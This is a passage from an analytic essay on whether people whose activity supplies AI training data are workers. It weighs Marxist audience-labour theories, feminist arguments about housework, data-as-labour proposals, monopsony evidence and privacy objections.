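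Defenders of the consumer view can answer that the drivers' homework is work because their employer demands it, while nobody demands that the searcher search. This seems right about the searcher, but obligation can't be the only test. A volunteer who spends evenings writing code for a free AI model has no employer or obligation to do so, yet is plainly helping to make AI. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan's definition excludes the volunteer. A more natural distinction would be that the volunteer is trying to build an AI system and the searcher is trying to catch a bus. But a test based on people's purposes causes problems in other cases, such as that of the rideshare driver.

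### The six cases

| Person | Hired by an organisation that makes or uses AI? | What they get in return | AI worker on this definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labeller | Yes, sometimes through another firm | Money for the labels | Yes |
| Rideshare driver | Yes | Money for the trips | Yes |
| CAPTCHA solver | No | Entry to a website | No |
| Chatbot user | No | Answers to questions | No |
| Searcher | No | Search results | No |
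| Poster | No | Readers or viewers | No |

The table uses "hired" because "contracted" would be ambiguous. Chatbot users accept terms of service, which are normally a contract with the company that makes the AI. The definition must mean a contract to do work, so we need some idea of what work is before we can apply it. We can't get that idea from paperwork, since Yang's data workers had no formal contracts but were obviously doing a job.

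The driver is the hardest case for the definition. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan cite rideshare drivers as workers who receive reimbursement "for the data they provide to train AI technologies". But in the case described here, the fare pays for the trip, and the driver would earn the same if the app recorded nothing. The driver therefore isn't an AI worker if the test is being paid for data. The driver is trying to get a passenger across town, just as the searcher is trying to find a timetable, and the training data is a by-product of both.

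Being managed by AI is different from helping to make it. The definition also counts people managed by an algorithm as trainers, so it could include drivers on that basis. But they would then be AI workers even if nobody ever trained anything on their trips.

Including drivers just because they have a contract doesn't work well either. Jonker's professor, who looks something up for a paper, is a university employee. Universities use AI systems, and she feeds data into one as part of her job, so on a literal reading she is a trainer. She also fits the footnote's description of a consumer, because she uses a search engine to find information. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan would presumably call her a consumer because of her purpose, but the driver's purpose has no more to do with AI than hers does.

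Requiring the contract to be with the company that collects the data could fix the definition. The rideshare driver would then count, but the professor wouldn't. The Microsoft employees whose use of Copilot helped train it would also count, but not a subscriber who writes the same code at home. I think this is the most sensible version of the view, although it has odd results when several companies are involved. The Social Science Research Council describes how data on delivery drivers trains the same AI that monitors them. It also reports a suspicion that Netradyne, which makes one of the monitoring systems, uses the data to build detailed maps for self-driving vehicles. Those drivers work for a delivery business, not for Netradyne, so the revised definition would class them with the searcher for any maps Netradyne made from their data, even though they produced that data on the job.

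The CAPTCHA solver presents the opposite problem, because only the lack of a contract keeps them from counting as an AI worker. They do the same task as an image labeller or a transcriber. They don't fit the footnote's description of a consumer either, since nobody goes to a website to solve the puzzle. If the operators of the early reCAPTCHA had no longer wanted transcriptions, they could have dropped the unknown word and kept the control word, and visitors would have had less to type. The argument that worked for the searcher therefore fails here. A task can be work for someone else even if it is harmless and, like this puzzle, takes no longer than an ordinary CAPTCHA.

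A chatbot user who picks the better of two answers is doing something between ordinary use and work. The choice isn't needed to get an answer, so it is more than a by-product of using the chatbot, but the user can ignore the request and carry on. It resembles filling in a customer survey, which few people would call a job, even though companies also pay professionals for their opinions.

The poster may not be the AI company's consumer. If the company collects her text from the open web, she may never have used its products, and the readers she gained came from another firm's site. The company hasn't given her access to anything in return for the training data, so the footnote's reason for excluding users doesn't apply to her.

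## The view that users are unpaid workers

The consumer view fits the searcher but is harder to apply to the CAPTCHA solver and the poster. On the rival view, all three are unpaid workers. Most of the argument for this view comes from Marxists writing about advertising on television and social media. Some of it applies easily to AI training, but some barely applies.

### Audiences who work for advertisers

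The debate began when Dallas Smythe, in *Communications* (1977), accused other Marxists of ignoring what media companies sell. They treated newspapers and television as makers of ideology, the "invisible glue" of capitalism. Smythe argued that media companies sell audiences to advertisers, an idea known as the audience commodity. An advertiser buys the attention of a predictable number of people of a certain age, sex and income, and ratings firms such as A.C. Nielsen check that the station delivered them. Free programmes attract the audience, like the "free lunch" that saloons once put out to bring in drinkers.

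Serra and Schoolman had made much the same point in *Television Delivers People* four years earlier. Smythe added that the audience works, by learning which brands to buy and then spending its income on them. Advertisers tell viewers that they have a problem, such as acne or burglars, and that a certain product will solve it. Viewers have to sort through thousands of these claims to make a shopping list, which Smythe regards as the last stage of the manufacturer's marketing. They also pay to take part. Smythe calculated that in Canada in 1975, audiences directly bore about three times as much of the cost as broadcasters and cable companies did.

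Smythe went further and claimed that most people's waking hours are all work time. In 1850 the average American worker had 42 hours a week left after 70 hours on the job and 56 asleep. By 1960 the paid week had shrunk to about 39.5 hours, but commuting, chores, repairs and second jobs took up most of the gain, leaving only 49 hours. In 1970 the average person spent 48 hours a week on television (23), radio (18), and newspapers and magazines (7), although Smythe acknowledged that people did much of their watching and listening while doing other things.

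These figures measure how much time advertisers could reach, not how much work anyone did. A driver who ignores the advertisements on the car radio does no work for the advertiser, even by Smythe's description of that work.

In *Blindspots about Western Marxism* (1978), Graham Murdock agreed that Marxists should pay more attention to the economics of the media, but objected that Smythe had taken North America as the model for everywhere else. In Europe, as Smythe himself noted, states had kept much of broadcasting out of advertisers' control.

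Murdock's objection also applies to AI, and it doesn't depend on any theory of value. A programmer who pays for Copilot isn't part of an audience that GitHub sells to advertisers, yet GitHub trains on that programmer's code by default. If supplying training data is work, it must be for a reason other than Smythe's.

### Watching as a working day

The next version of the argument relies on Marx's idea of surplus value. In Marx's theory, the value of goods comes from the labour time needed to make them. Suppose a worker adds $25 of value an hour for eight hours and gets a wage of $100. She covers her wage in the first four hours. In the other four she produces another $100 of surplus value, which her employer keeps. Marx calls this exploitation even if the employer pays the going rate and has cheated nobody, so the term doesn't mean quite the same as taking unfair advantage of someone.

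In *Probing the Blindspot*, Jhally (1982) argued that Smythe's idea of the audience commodity needed more theory to survive. Jhally and Livant developed that theory further in *Watching as Working* (1986). They thought Smythe was wrong to locate the audience's work in shopping. A television network has no control over shopping and can sell only the time that people spend watching, so Jhally and Livant took watching itself to be the work.

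Jhally and Livant give the example of a half-hour comedy that costs the network $400,000. It has 24 minutes of programme and twelve 30-second advertisements, which sell for $100,000 each and bring in $1.2 million. Four advertisements cover the cost of the programme. Jhally and Livant say that viewers watch those four for themselves, just as the worker works her first four hours for herself, and watch the other eight for the network, which keeps $800,000. If the network cuts a minute of the programme to fit two more advertisements, viewers watch ten for the network, which has in effect lengthened their working day.

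This arithmetic treats the programme as a wage, but a viewer who makes tea during the advertisements receives the whole wage without doing any of the work. The network also loses nothing unless the ratings firm detects the viewer's absence. Jhally and Livant say that watching as working is both a metaphor and a real economic process, but the metaphor is easier to accept than the economic claim.

### Free labour

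Early internet users built things that other people came to see, whereas television viewers mostly watched. In early 1999, seven of America Online's 15,000 volunteers asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages for hosting its chat rooms. Tiziana Terranova's *Free Labor* (2000) treats these volunteers as one example of what she calls free labour, which is both unpaid and freely given, "enjoyed and exploited". It includes building websites, modifying software and writing to mailing lists. Even visiting a site counts, because visits bring in advertising money.

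Some writers at the time saw this activity as a gift economy growing outside capitalism. Terranova replied that companies already depended on the gifts. When Netscape released the code of its web browser in 1998, volunteers could fix its bugs without pay. One critic pointed out that the company had just had a bad quarter and was hinting at job cuts.

Two points in support of this view don't depend on Marx. Labour isn't the same as employment, as Terranova also stresses. And the volunteers could have enjoyed what they did and still have been working, since plenty of people enjoy their paid jobs.

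Terranova doesn't conclude that every user is exploited. In the early online communities, she writes, people gave their time in return for the pleasure of talking to each other, and this labour was both unpaid and willingly given. When Terranova (2000) announced the essay on a mailing list, she called users' labour "sometimes exploited", but it's less clear how to tell when it is. *From Terranova to Terra Firma* (2010) fairly criticises her for not investigating who holds power over whom. Only a handful of the AOL volunteers turned against the company. The rest may have been content, or they may have thought that complaining was hopeless, and these explanations lead to different verdicts on whether they were exploited.

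### Exploitation without limit

The media theorist Christian Fuchs applied Smythe's idea to social media. In *Dallas Smythe Today* (Fuchs, 2012), he describes how a company such as Facebook makes its money:

1. The company buys equipment and pays employees to build a platform, which it then gives away.
2. Users spend time on the platform. They write posts, make friends and look at pages, and the company records all of it.
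3. The company sells advertisers access to groups of users, whom it selects by means of these records.

Fuchs argues that users and employees both produce what the company sells in the last step, but only the employees get wages. If Facebook had to pay people for the time that users put in, its costs would rise and its profits would fall. He measures exploitation with Marx's ratio of surplus value *s* to wages *v*:

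$$e = \frac{s}{v}$$

A worker who produces $200 of value for a wage of $100 has a rate of exploitation of 100%. If her wage fell to $10, the rate would be 190 ÷ 10, or 1,900%, and at $1 it would be 19,900%. The rate grows without limit as the wage approaches zero, and users get no wage, which is why Fuchs claims they are "infinitely exploited".

That sounds worse than it is, because the ratio shows only what share of the time is paid. Someone who uses Facebook for a minute a year is infinitely exploited too, and exactly as much as someone who spends five hours a day on it. To say how much unpaid labour there is, one has to count hours, and Fuchs does this as well. Users spent 10.5 billion minutes a day on Facebook in January 2011. Over a year that comes to about 64 billion hours, or the working time of 35.5 million full-time employees. (He also writes "35 billion" at one point, which is a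 slip.)

The infinite rate of exploitation also depends on Fuchs giving access to Facebook a value of zero. He argues that access isn't a wage because people can't buy food with it. He also works out the rate if whatever Facebook spends on the platform counts as pay in kind. Facebook's costs in 2011 were $1.955 billion and its revenue exceeded them by $1.756 billion, which makes the rate about 90%. Fuchs prints 111% because he divided the costs by the profit rather than the profit by the costs. He thinks users are exploited on either calculation, but at 90% they are exploited slightly less than the worker in the example above, who gets half of what she produces.

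### Seventy cents a year

Arvidsson and Colleoni, in *Value in Informational Capitalism and on the Internet* (2012), challenged the claim that users are infinitely exploited. Facebook made a profit of $355 million in 2010 and had about 500 million users, so each user lost about $0.70 a year to exploitation.

In his reply, *With or Without Marx?* (2012), Fuchs accuses his critics of confusing value with price. Marx measured value in hours of work, whereas price is an amount of money. If 500 million people each spend 90 hours a year on the platform, he counts 45 billion hours of unpaid work, whatever the data sells for. He argues that factory workers are likewise exploited when they make goods, even if nobody buys what they make.

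This reply works only for people who accept Marx's theory of value. Everyone else will want to know what the hours were worth, which can be calculated from the two sides' own figures. A profit of $355 million spread over 45 billion hours is less than one cent an hour. Even if Facebook had given users its entire revenue for 2011, they would have received about six cents an hour.

It doesn't follow that users aren't workers, since people can work hard at something that earns very little. A small loss per person isn't much of a defence either, if the company inflicts it on 500 million people. Fuchs adds that Facebook is only one of many places where people work unpaid, along with Google, YouTube and their own kitchens, and this doesn't depend on Marx. What the $0.70 does damage is the suggestion that Facebook was keeping back a living wage. (Facebook was young in 2010, and later estimates of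 what users' data is worth differ a good deal.)

Arvidsson and Colleoni also argue that the value users create online has little to do with the time they spend. Fuchs tested this in June 2012 with Google's ad planning tool. Advertising to people who searched for "Michael Jackson" would have cost about €1,000 a day, compared with about €34 for Cat Power, a much less famous singer. More people had spent time searching for Jackson, so Google earned more.

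But Fuchs also reports that the most expensive search terms were "insurance", "loans" and "mortgage". Searching for a mortgage takes no longer than searching for a singer, but advertisers pay more for the mortgage search because they hope to sell a mortgage. Fuchs could answer that this is only a difference in price, but then his own test, which is measured in euros, wouldn't be evidence about value either.

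Time spent is an even worse measure of what a user contributes to AI training. Under Joachims's method, a user who spends a few seconds skipping results can supply more training data than one who spends an hour reading the top result.

Finally, they argue that social media companies get most of their value from the stock market rather than from their users. Facebook made a net profit of $1 billion in 2011, but its shares were worth $70 billion in June 2012. Fuchs replies that a share is a claim on the profits investors expect in the future, so a high share price doesn't show that those profits come from something other than users. He seems right, and his point doesn't depend on Marxist theory.

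Other Marxists think Fuchs has misread Marx. Comor (2015), in *Revisiting Marx's value theory*, says that Arvidsson and Colleoni have misread Marx too. Bolaño (2015), in *Digitalisation and Labour*, rejects the idea that merely surfing a website with targeted advertising is labour. These disputes about what Marx meant by productive labour matter little to anyone who rejects his theory of value.

### Rent from advertisers

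Ursula Huws, and separately Jakob Rigi and Robert Prey, argue that platforms collect rent from advertisers rather than extracting surplus value from users. In their view, a shoe company makes its profit from the people who make shoes, then passes part of it to Facebook to reach customers, much as a shop pays a landlord extra for premises on a busy street. Passers-by make the street expensive, but they don't work for the landlord.

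The distinction between rent and surplus value is part of Marx's theory, but the comparison with the street makes sense without it. People can be the source of a company's income without working for it.

However, calling the income rent doesn't quite settle whether users are workers. Jhally and Livant also call what advertisers pay "a kind of rent", but conclude that the audience works because the network would have nothing to rent out if nobody watched. The landlord could say the same about passers-by, so this isn't a very good reason to count watching as work.

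The rent argument is much weaker for AI training. When programmers accept or reject Cursor's suggestions, Cursor uses their choices to improve a product that it sells, so they are in effect helping to build it. No advertiser is paying for access to them.

### Whether unpaid means exploited

The media scholar David Hesmondhalgh raised a simpler objection in 2010, which doesn't depend on any view about Marx. He questioned whether people are exploited just because nobody pays them. An amateur choir, for example, may rehearse every week and sell concert tickets without anyone exploiting the singers.

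Hesmondhalgh also called Smythe's account "crude, reductionist and functionalist" and said that it had lost touch with practical politics. Fuchs answers that Smythe worked with trade unions and campaigned for public broadcasting. This defends Smythe's politics but does not address whether unpaid users are exploited.

Fuchs gives a better answer elsewhere in the same paper, where he lists three elements of exploitation. Lack of pay alone doesn't establish any of them. First, users are under pressure to join, because their social lives would be poorer without the platform. Second, the company owns the platform and the profit. Third, it turns the time users spend there into data that it owns and can sell. The choir has none of these features, as long as the singers can leave and the ticket money goes to the choir.

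The pressure to join is the weakest of the three. Fuchs calls users "online slaves", but he also writes that people who leave the dominant platforms are likely to be more isolated, whereas slaves who stopped working were likely to be killed. The pressure also varies greatly between users. Someone whose relatives all live abroad and use a single app may have little choice about joining it, while someone looking up a bus timetable can switch search engines in a few seconds. If exploitation requires pressure, some users are exploited and many aren't, which is closer to Terranova's position than to Fuchs's.

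### The comparison with housework

Arvidsson had also argued that labour must have a price before Marx's theory can apply to it. Fuchs replied that, by that reasoning, slaves and housewives would not be exploited either. Feminists had been making a similar argument about housework since the 1970s. Mariarosa Dalla Costa, Selma James and Silvia Federici held that cooking, cleaning and raising children were work, and that people overlooked this because women were supposed to do them out of love. Employers benefited because somebody had to feed and look after their workers.

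Kylie Jarrett applied the argument about unpaid housework to the internet in 2015 with the figure of the "digital housewife". Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the figure and writes that every user, whatever their gender, does essential and mostly unpaid work of this kind. Companies now describe this work as friendship and sharing, much as husbands described housework as love. In 2014 Laurel Ptak adapted the old demand for wages for housework in *Wages for Facebook*.

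The comparison shows that an activity done out of affection can still be work. It also helps explain which users people take seriously as workers. Terranova noticed that people were readier to see labour in writing free software than in chatting for AOL, and she blamed a masculine idea of labour.

The view that users are unpaid workers fits some users much better than others. A woman who runs a support group on Facebook, welcoming newcomers and calming quarrels, is doing what AOL's volunteers did and something like what a parent does at home, and other people rely on her. Looking up a bus timetable is more like checking the weather before going out, which few feminists would have counted as housework.

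Comparing users to housewives also poses a problem for Marxists because, as Bolaño points out, domestic labour is "unproductive" in Marx's technical sense. It produces no surplus value, although society couldn't survive without it. Bolaño puts his own job as a professor at a public university in the same category. If he is right, the comparison doesn't support Fuchs's claim that users produce surplus value. But it allows one to argue that users work without making that claim, since hardly anyone would say that professors don't work.

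### One scale for users and data workers

Casilli's paper brings the argument to AI. It develops ideas from his book *Waiting for Robots*, and puts unpaid users on the same scale as people who label data for money. Two features mark out what he calls digital labour. One is taskification, which means breaking an activity into small separate pieces, and the other is datafication, which means turning it into records. Pay isn't part of the definition. The kinds of platform he describes differ in what people do there and in whether they earn anything:

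| Kind of platform | What people do | What they earn | How it can help AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-demand services, such as Uber | Drive, deliver or do freelance jobs | A fee for the service | Records of trips improve routing and driving software |
| Micro-task sites, such as Scale | Tag images or answer very short surveys | Small sums, and sometimes nothing | The tags are training examples |
| Social media, such as Instagram and TikTok | Post, watch, comment and flag | Money for a few creators, nothing for nearly everyone else | Companies train models on posts and reactions |

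Casilli borrows from several older ideas about unrecognised labour, including Smythe's account of audiences and feminist accounts of housework. He also uses the idea of consumer work, in which a company hands its customers a job its staff used to do. People assemble their own furniture, print their own tickets and scan their own shopping. He considers reCAPTCHA a similar case, except that the result also trains AI. He is more doubtful about "immaterial labour", a term for the creative and intellectual work of shaping tastes and culture, because much of the work platforms need is repetitive.

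His own contribution is the idea of "inconspicuous production", a phrase he takes from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman. Every job has parts that people notice and parts they don't. A lawyer appears in court but also puts papers in a file. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid micro-tasks, is paid for the tasks but not for looking for them, learning how to do them or sorting out payment problems. Most social media users do only the unnoticed, unpaid part.

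Paid workers can also be quite close to users in their contracts and pay. Casilli, in *'End-to-end' ethical artificial intelligence*, notes that micro-task sites usually bind workers by participation agreements that resemble the terms of service consumers click through. He cites a 2018 ILO estimate that these workers earned $3.31 an hour on average, including time spent looking for tasks.

Micro-tasks and ordinary Facebook use are still very different, even if there is no obvious cut-off point between them. Many people do micro-tasks because they need the money, as Casilli himself stresses, and $3.31 is more than fifty times what each user would have received per hour if Facebook had shared out all its 2011 revenue.

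The definition is also very broad, and critics complain that this makes it less useful. Casilli writes that taskification and datafication are embedded in "all human activities". A watch that measures its owner's heartbeat at night turns sleep into data, but even Smythe didn't count sleep as work. It seems more natural to say that the company is taking something from the sleeper than that the sleeper is working, which is closer to how Shoshana Zuboff and Nick Srnicek describe these companies.

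Williams and Miceli also want people to recognise users' contributions as labour. They want companies to tell users what they do with users' data, users to be able to seek fair compensation, and everyone to be free to opt in or out of helping to develop AI. These demands don't depend on surplus value, and the economists who propose a market in personal data also call for payment. Williams and Miceli also point to people who can't easily refuse, such as employees, students and refugees whose institutions make them use a product that collects training data. They ask whether this is still willing participation or forced labour. Fuchs's point about pressure is much more convincing for someone who has to use the product to keep a job or get aid than for the average Facebook user.

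Consumer work offers a version of this view that does not depend on the labour theory of value. In this version, people work for a company when they do for free a job that the company would otherwise have had to pay someone to do. This fits CAPTCHA solvers very well, because people who solved the early word puzzles did the job of paid typists. It also fits chatbot users who pick the better of two answers, because companies pay raters to do the same. Search engine users are harder to include. A company can hire experts to judge its search results, but it would never have hired people to look up things they needed themselves, such as a bus timetable.

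## The view that data should be regulated as labour

Some writers want law and business to treat users' data like labour, even if the activities that produce it, such as looking up a bus timetable, aren't work. They need to show only that doing so would work better than the present arrangement.

The view draws on *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked an online culture where users neither get paid for their data nor pay for the services they use. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl took up the idea in *Radical Markets* (2018). The best short statement of it is the article *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl.

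### Data as capital and data as labour

Under what Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues call data as capital, which is the present practice, data is an asset of the company that records it. Data as labour is their alternative. (The proposal to treat users as investors sometimes goes by the same name.) They compare the two on five issues:

| Issue | Data as capital | Data as labour |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data | The company | The individual user |
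| Whom the rewards should encourage | Entrepreneurs, to innovate | Ordinary users, to supply more and better data |
| What people do as AI takes over jobs | Live on a basic income from the state, or do jobs that AI can't | Get paid for data work |
| Where people find self-esteem | Outside work | Partly in data work, as "digital dignity" |
| The bargain between users and companies | Free services for free data | A market for data, with institutions strong enough to check the big platforms |

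They point to slavery and feudalism to show that a society can reclassify something valuable. Masters and lords treated other people's farm work as a possession, until later reforms gave workers recognition and a share of what they produced. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because slaves were plainly working, while it is disputed whether people using a search engine are. They also admit that their two columns are too simple. AI needs computing power and programmers as well as data, and companies have to record and organise what users do before it is useful, but they doubt that users' fair share is negligible.

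Supporters of this view argue that when users provide data for free, the money goes to very few people. Firms like Facebook, Google and Microsoft were worth at least as much as Walmart but employed between a tenth and a hundredth as many workers.

They also argue that free data leaves out much of what AI needs to learn. People give data away while shopping or chatting, but the knowledge of an accountant or a nurse stays inside firms that won't share it for free. AI companies then pay labellers who know little about the subject, or get free answers from people through tools such as reCAPTCHA. This was a reasonable worry in 2018. Since then, companies have started paying some specialists very well for expert tasks, and Cursor learns from programmers while they work. The market has partly fixed the problem for rare expertise, but it has done nothing for people who use search engines.

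Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft, and they and their co-authors thank its chief executive for his encouragement. They also write that Microsoft might benefit if users saw themselves as producers, since Facebook and Google depended more heavily on free data. The connection doesn't make them wrong, but it is relevant because some of their evidence also comes from Microsoft.

### Monopsony

Users get nothing for their data, even if it is valuable, partly for historical reasons. Google and then Facebook funded free services with targeted advertising, and people got used to the arrangement before their data mattered much for AI. The other reason is monopsony, the buyer's counterpart of monopoly, in which a buyer can pay low prices because sellers have no good alternative.

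There doesn't have to be only one buyer. Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, define a firm's power by how few workers it would lose if it cut pay. The measure is the elasticity of labour supply, η, which is roughly the percentage change in the firm's workforce when it changes pay by 1%. With an elasticity of 2, a 10% pay cut costs the firm 20% of its workers. In a perfectly competitive market everyone would leave at once. In the simplest model, the most profitable wage *w* is

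$$w = \frac{\eta}{1 + \eta}\, v$$

where *v* is what a bit more work is worth to the firm. An elasticity of 2, which is about the median estimate for ordinary firms, gives workers two-thirds of that value.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cited early results suggesting that requesters on Amazon Mechanical Turk have monopsony power, even though workers can easily switch between tasks. The published study, *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020), analysed a large set of tasks collected from the site and five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave elasticities of around 0.1, so a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the work. Under the formula, this implies a wage of 9% of what the work is worth. The 9% is not a literal estimate, because the formula assumes that pay is the firm's only tool and labour supply its only constraint,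 and Caldwell and colleagues warn that real firms face other constraints.

*Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) found that workers on platforms for short-term remote jobs captured a substantial share of the gains, even though job seekers far outnumbered jobs. Clients find it hard to search through candidates, and candidates differ enough that they don't compete directly. An illustrator with an unusual style might have some of this protection when AI companies want her pictures. The person looking up a bus has very little of it, because many other people make the same search.

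Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues extrapolate from Mechanical Turk to users, reasoning that if small requesters have this much power, Facebook and Google must have far more. Size alone doesn't establish this because, as Caldwell and colleagues point out, even a very large employer has little power if workers see other jobs as close substitutes.

The Bing evidence is more relevant because it comes from searchers. Microsoft ran a large programme that gave people loyalty points for searching with Bing. The number of searches active members made was even less sensitive to the points than Mechanical Turk workers' labour is to pay. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues gave no figure and described the study as still under way.

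They take this as a further sign of monopsony, but a more ordinary explanation is that people search when they want to find something out, and someone who needs one bus timetable won't look it up five times for the points. Looking only at active members also probably misses people who joined or left because of the points, and those people would tell us more about whether Bing has to compete for its users. Nor do the points show that members are workers rather than consumers, since supermarkets and airlines also run loyalty schemes for their customers.

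Low elasticities also weaken the claim that paying for data would make AI more productive. Suppose the elasticity stays at 0.1 and a company raises pay elevenfold, from 9% of what the work is worth to all of it. It would get only about 27% more work (11 to the power of 0.1 is 1.27). The raise would mostly move money from companies to users, which might be fairer but wouldn't produce a large increase in data. Paying might still bring better data from people who know more, though neither study tested this.

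### What people ordinarily call work

Jonker argues for a similar policy on different grounds. He starts by conceding that most user data isn't the product of work in the ordinary sense, and explains why with an example of two people who play the shooting game Call of Duty.

Joti is an investment analyst who plays video games to unwind. When her spouse calls her to dinner with the children, she says she's busy. Her spouse can reply that she isn't busy because she's only playing a game, and that seems to settle the matter. Johan plays professionally, and he is practising exactly the same manoeuvre when his spouse calls him to dinner. His spouse can complain that he always works at dinnertime, but can't sensibly say that he isn't busy.

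Jonker takes this as evidence that people give work priority over other things, as well as expecting it to take effort and earn pay or thanks. He accepts that workaholics give work too much priority and that parents mostly aren't paid for theirs. Most data contributions fit this description of work poorly. People don't delay a family dinner to provide a search engine with clicks, and a click takes hardly any effort.

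The two players differ in pay as well as priority, so comparing them can't show whether pay or priority makes the difference. An amateur training hard for a first tournament would be a better test, and people would probably disagree about whether he was busy. Jonker also has no survey to support his claims about what most people would say. Still, he seems right about the searcher. He may be less right about the woman who runs a support group on Facebook. She could easily be late for dinner because two members were quarrelling, and her family might accept the excuse.

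His claim is only about typical data. He exempts people who do tasks on Mechanical Turk or give feedback to train AI, since these contributions take skill and usually earn money. So on his account, an image labeller is doing work. A chatbot user who picks the better of two answers is harder to classify, because the choice takes a second and is unpaid.

Jonker doesn't think any of this counts against regulating data as labour. Ordinary ideas of work took shape largely in factories and in European philosophy, and for a long time they left out housework. These ideas explain why the proposal strikes people as silly, but lawmakers can have other reasons for adopting it.

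### Bargaining power

Those reasons come from asking why labour needs special laws in the first place. Jonker's answer is bargaining asymmetry, a standing imbalance in which one side can walk away at little cost and the other can't. He traces it to three features of the labour market, and finds a counterpart to each in the market for data:

| Feature | Labour | Users' data |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone takes part | Most people need a steady income, and selling their labour is the easiest way to get one | Nearly everyone online uses services that depend on collecting data |
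| The other side has the stronger threat to leave | A firm can usually carry on without one worker, who can't produce as efficiently alone | One person's data makes almost no difference to an AI system, while a popular platform is hard to leave |
| The terms are open-ended | No contract can list every task, so employers keep wide discretion | Companies keep data in case they find new uses for it, and their terms allow this |

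The first pair is the weakest. A worker who quits may be unable to pay the rent, but users don't live on income from their data, so someone who gives up a search engine loses only the service. Jonker's reason for the asymmetry in labour, the need for a steady wage, therefore doesn't apply to users. Some people badly need the service, for instance to apply for jobs, but they depend on it as customers. Nearly every household also buys electricity, from a company that could easily do without any one of them, and we protect those households with consumer law.

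Jonker could answer that users, unlike electricity customers, contribute to production. That difference is real, but it doesn't single out labour either. A dairy farmer who sells to one big processor contributes to production and has little bargaining power, but she sells milk rather than labour. Many countries let such farmers bargain together through cooperatives without treating them as the processor's employees. Users might need similar powers without being anything like employees.

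Users are worse off than workers in one way, because a firm that loses a worker has to find a replacement, while Jonker puts the marginal value of one person's data (how much the total value changes when that data is added or removed) very close to zero. But many users, including the searcher, can leave more easily than workers can.

Jonker doesn't expect competition to help, because even a small platform needn't fear what one user does alone. This seems too quick, since users can all leave without organising, as a bakery's customers will if its bread is bad. But they have to notice the problem first, and searchers notice bad results much more readily than what a company does with their clicks. Competition will therefore probably improve search results more than the terms on which companies use people's data.

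That makes users' ignorance more important than Jonker allows. He argues that it isn't the root of the problem, since people who understand the terms still can't change them. European rules on cookies, the files that websites use to track visitors, require companies to ask first, and the main result has been that users are irritated but agree anyway. He uses this to distinguish users from investors, whom securities law protects mainly by making companies disclose information. He thinks disclosure would do little for users unless they could also bargain.

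The third pair is broadly similar, but an employer has discretion over what the worker does next, while a platform has discretion over data the user has already given. Resigning ends a labeller's contribution, but a platform may keep a searcher's old clicks after the searcher leaves. Jonker's example is Cambridge Analytica, where data collected from Facebook for academic purposes ended up helping the Trump campaign profile potential swing voters. Shorter hours or a minimum wage for Facebook users would not have prevented that, but limits on reuse might have.

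Labour law has another purpose, which Jonker takes from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Labour can't be separated from the person who supplies it, so whoever buys eight hours of work also controls eight hours of someone's life. Limits on working hours and child labour address that problem, which clicking on a website barely raises. Jonker applies only the bargaining problem to data. His argument therefore supports data unions, which would negotiate for users as a group, and data strikes, in which users withhold data together. It gives much less support to an hourly wage for searching.

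None of this makes the searcher an AI worker. Jonker says in a footnote that the bargaining account is a theory of why we should regulate some productive activities as labour and shouldn't be taken as a definition of labour.

### A broad definition and six dimensions

*The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labour as "activities that produce digital records useful for capital generation". This labour can be paid or unpaid, and people can do it without knowing it.

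This definition has some odd results. Someone whose phone records her location while she walks the dog may be doing data labour, because the record can improve a navigation app. Someone paid to take part in a university's psychology experiment on Mechanical Turk may not be, because the results might never make anyone a profit. The definition depends on the money the data brings in rather than on what the person is doing. That suits a paper about giving the public more power over technology companies, but it would not work as a test of who is an AI worker, since nearly everyone online would pass.

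The six dimensions are more useful for classifying users. The table applies them to the searcher and the poster. The answers are approximate because each dimension is a matter of degree.

| Dimension | The searcher | The poster |
|---|---|---|
| Do they know that a company captures their data? | Often not | Yes, at least for the site they post on |
| Do they know how companies make money from it? | Perhaps for advertising, less often for training | Usually not, if another company trains AI on the post |
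| Do they produce it together with other people? | No | Often, through replies and discussion |
| Can outsiders get the data? | Mostly not, since search companies guard it | Yes, if the post is public |
| Could someone else easily replace them? | Yes | It varies; few people write in some languages |
| Is it part of how they earn a living? | Rarely | Not when they post for friends, but often for artists and journalists |

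Li and colleagues care about these answers because they affect how much power people have. The searcher has no colleagues, so they can stop without letting anyone down but have nobody to organise with. Searchers are also so replaceable that a strike by them would have to be enormous before a company noticed. The poster may belong to a community that can act together, as Reddit's volunteer moderators did when they negotiated for better tools, but leaving would then mean losing that community.

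People who are hard to replace have an advantage, just as a translator of a rare language can charge more. Li and colleagues suggest that people who write in languages missing from the training data could use this advantage, and that fans of a particular kind of film could withdraw their ratings from a recommendation system. These groups are much more promising than "everyone who searches", but they are far from the mass market in data that Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues have in mind.

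Li and colleagues also put less emphasis on pay. They consider the monetary value of a single piece of data largely speculative, and suggest that some contributors might prefer a say in what companies build. Telling people what happens to their data might leave less data for everyone. Contributors to Wikidata, a free public database, said they would be less motivated if others used their work mainly for profit.

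### Harm to people who were never asked

In *Data as Property?* (2020), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen thinks that a wage for data would leave most of the harm in place. She accepts that companies get rich from data they don't pay for and that users have a fair complaint. But she says that one person's data is nearly worthless by itself, and that a right to sell it wouldn't give users more bargaining power. She also doubts that users will organise as factory workers did, because companies design data collection to be painless and it rarely makes anyone angry enough to join a union.

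Payment might even make things worse. Viljoen discusses a report that the US immigration agency ICE bought access to a database that tracked millions of phones through weather and game apps, and used it to find and arrest people it suspected of being in the country illegally. If the apps had paid their users, the people arrested would have been no safer, and the trade in location data would have looked more respectable. Poorer users would also feel the most pressure to sell, leaving privacy to those who could afford to refuse the money.

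People who sell their data also can't know how it will be used. Those who tagged their friends in online photos in 2009 could hardly have guessed that companies working with the police would later use such pictures for facial recognition, and the friends hadn't agreed to anything.

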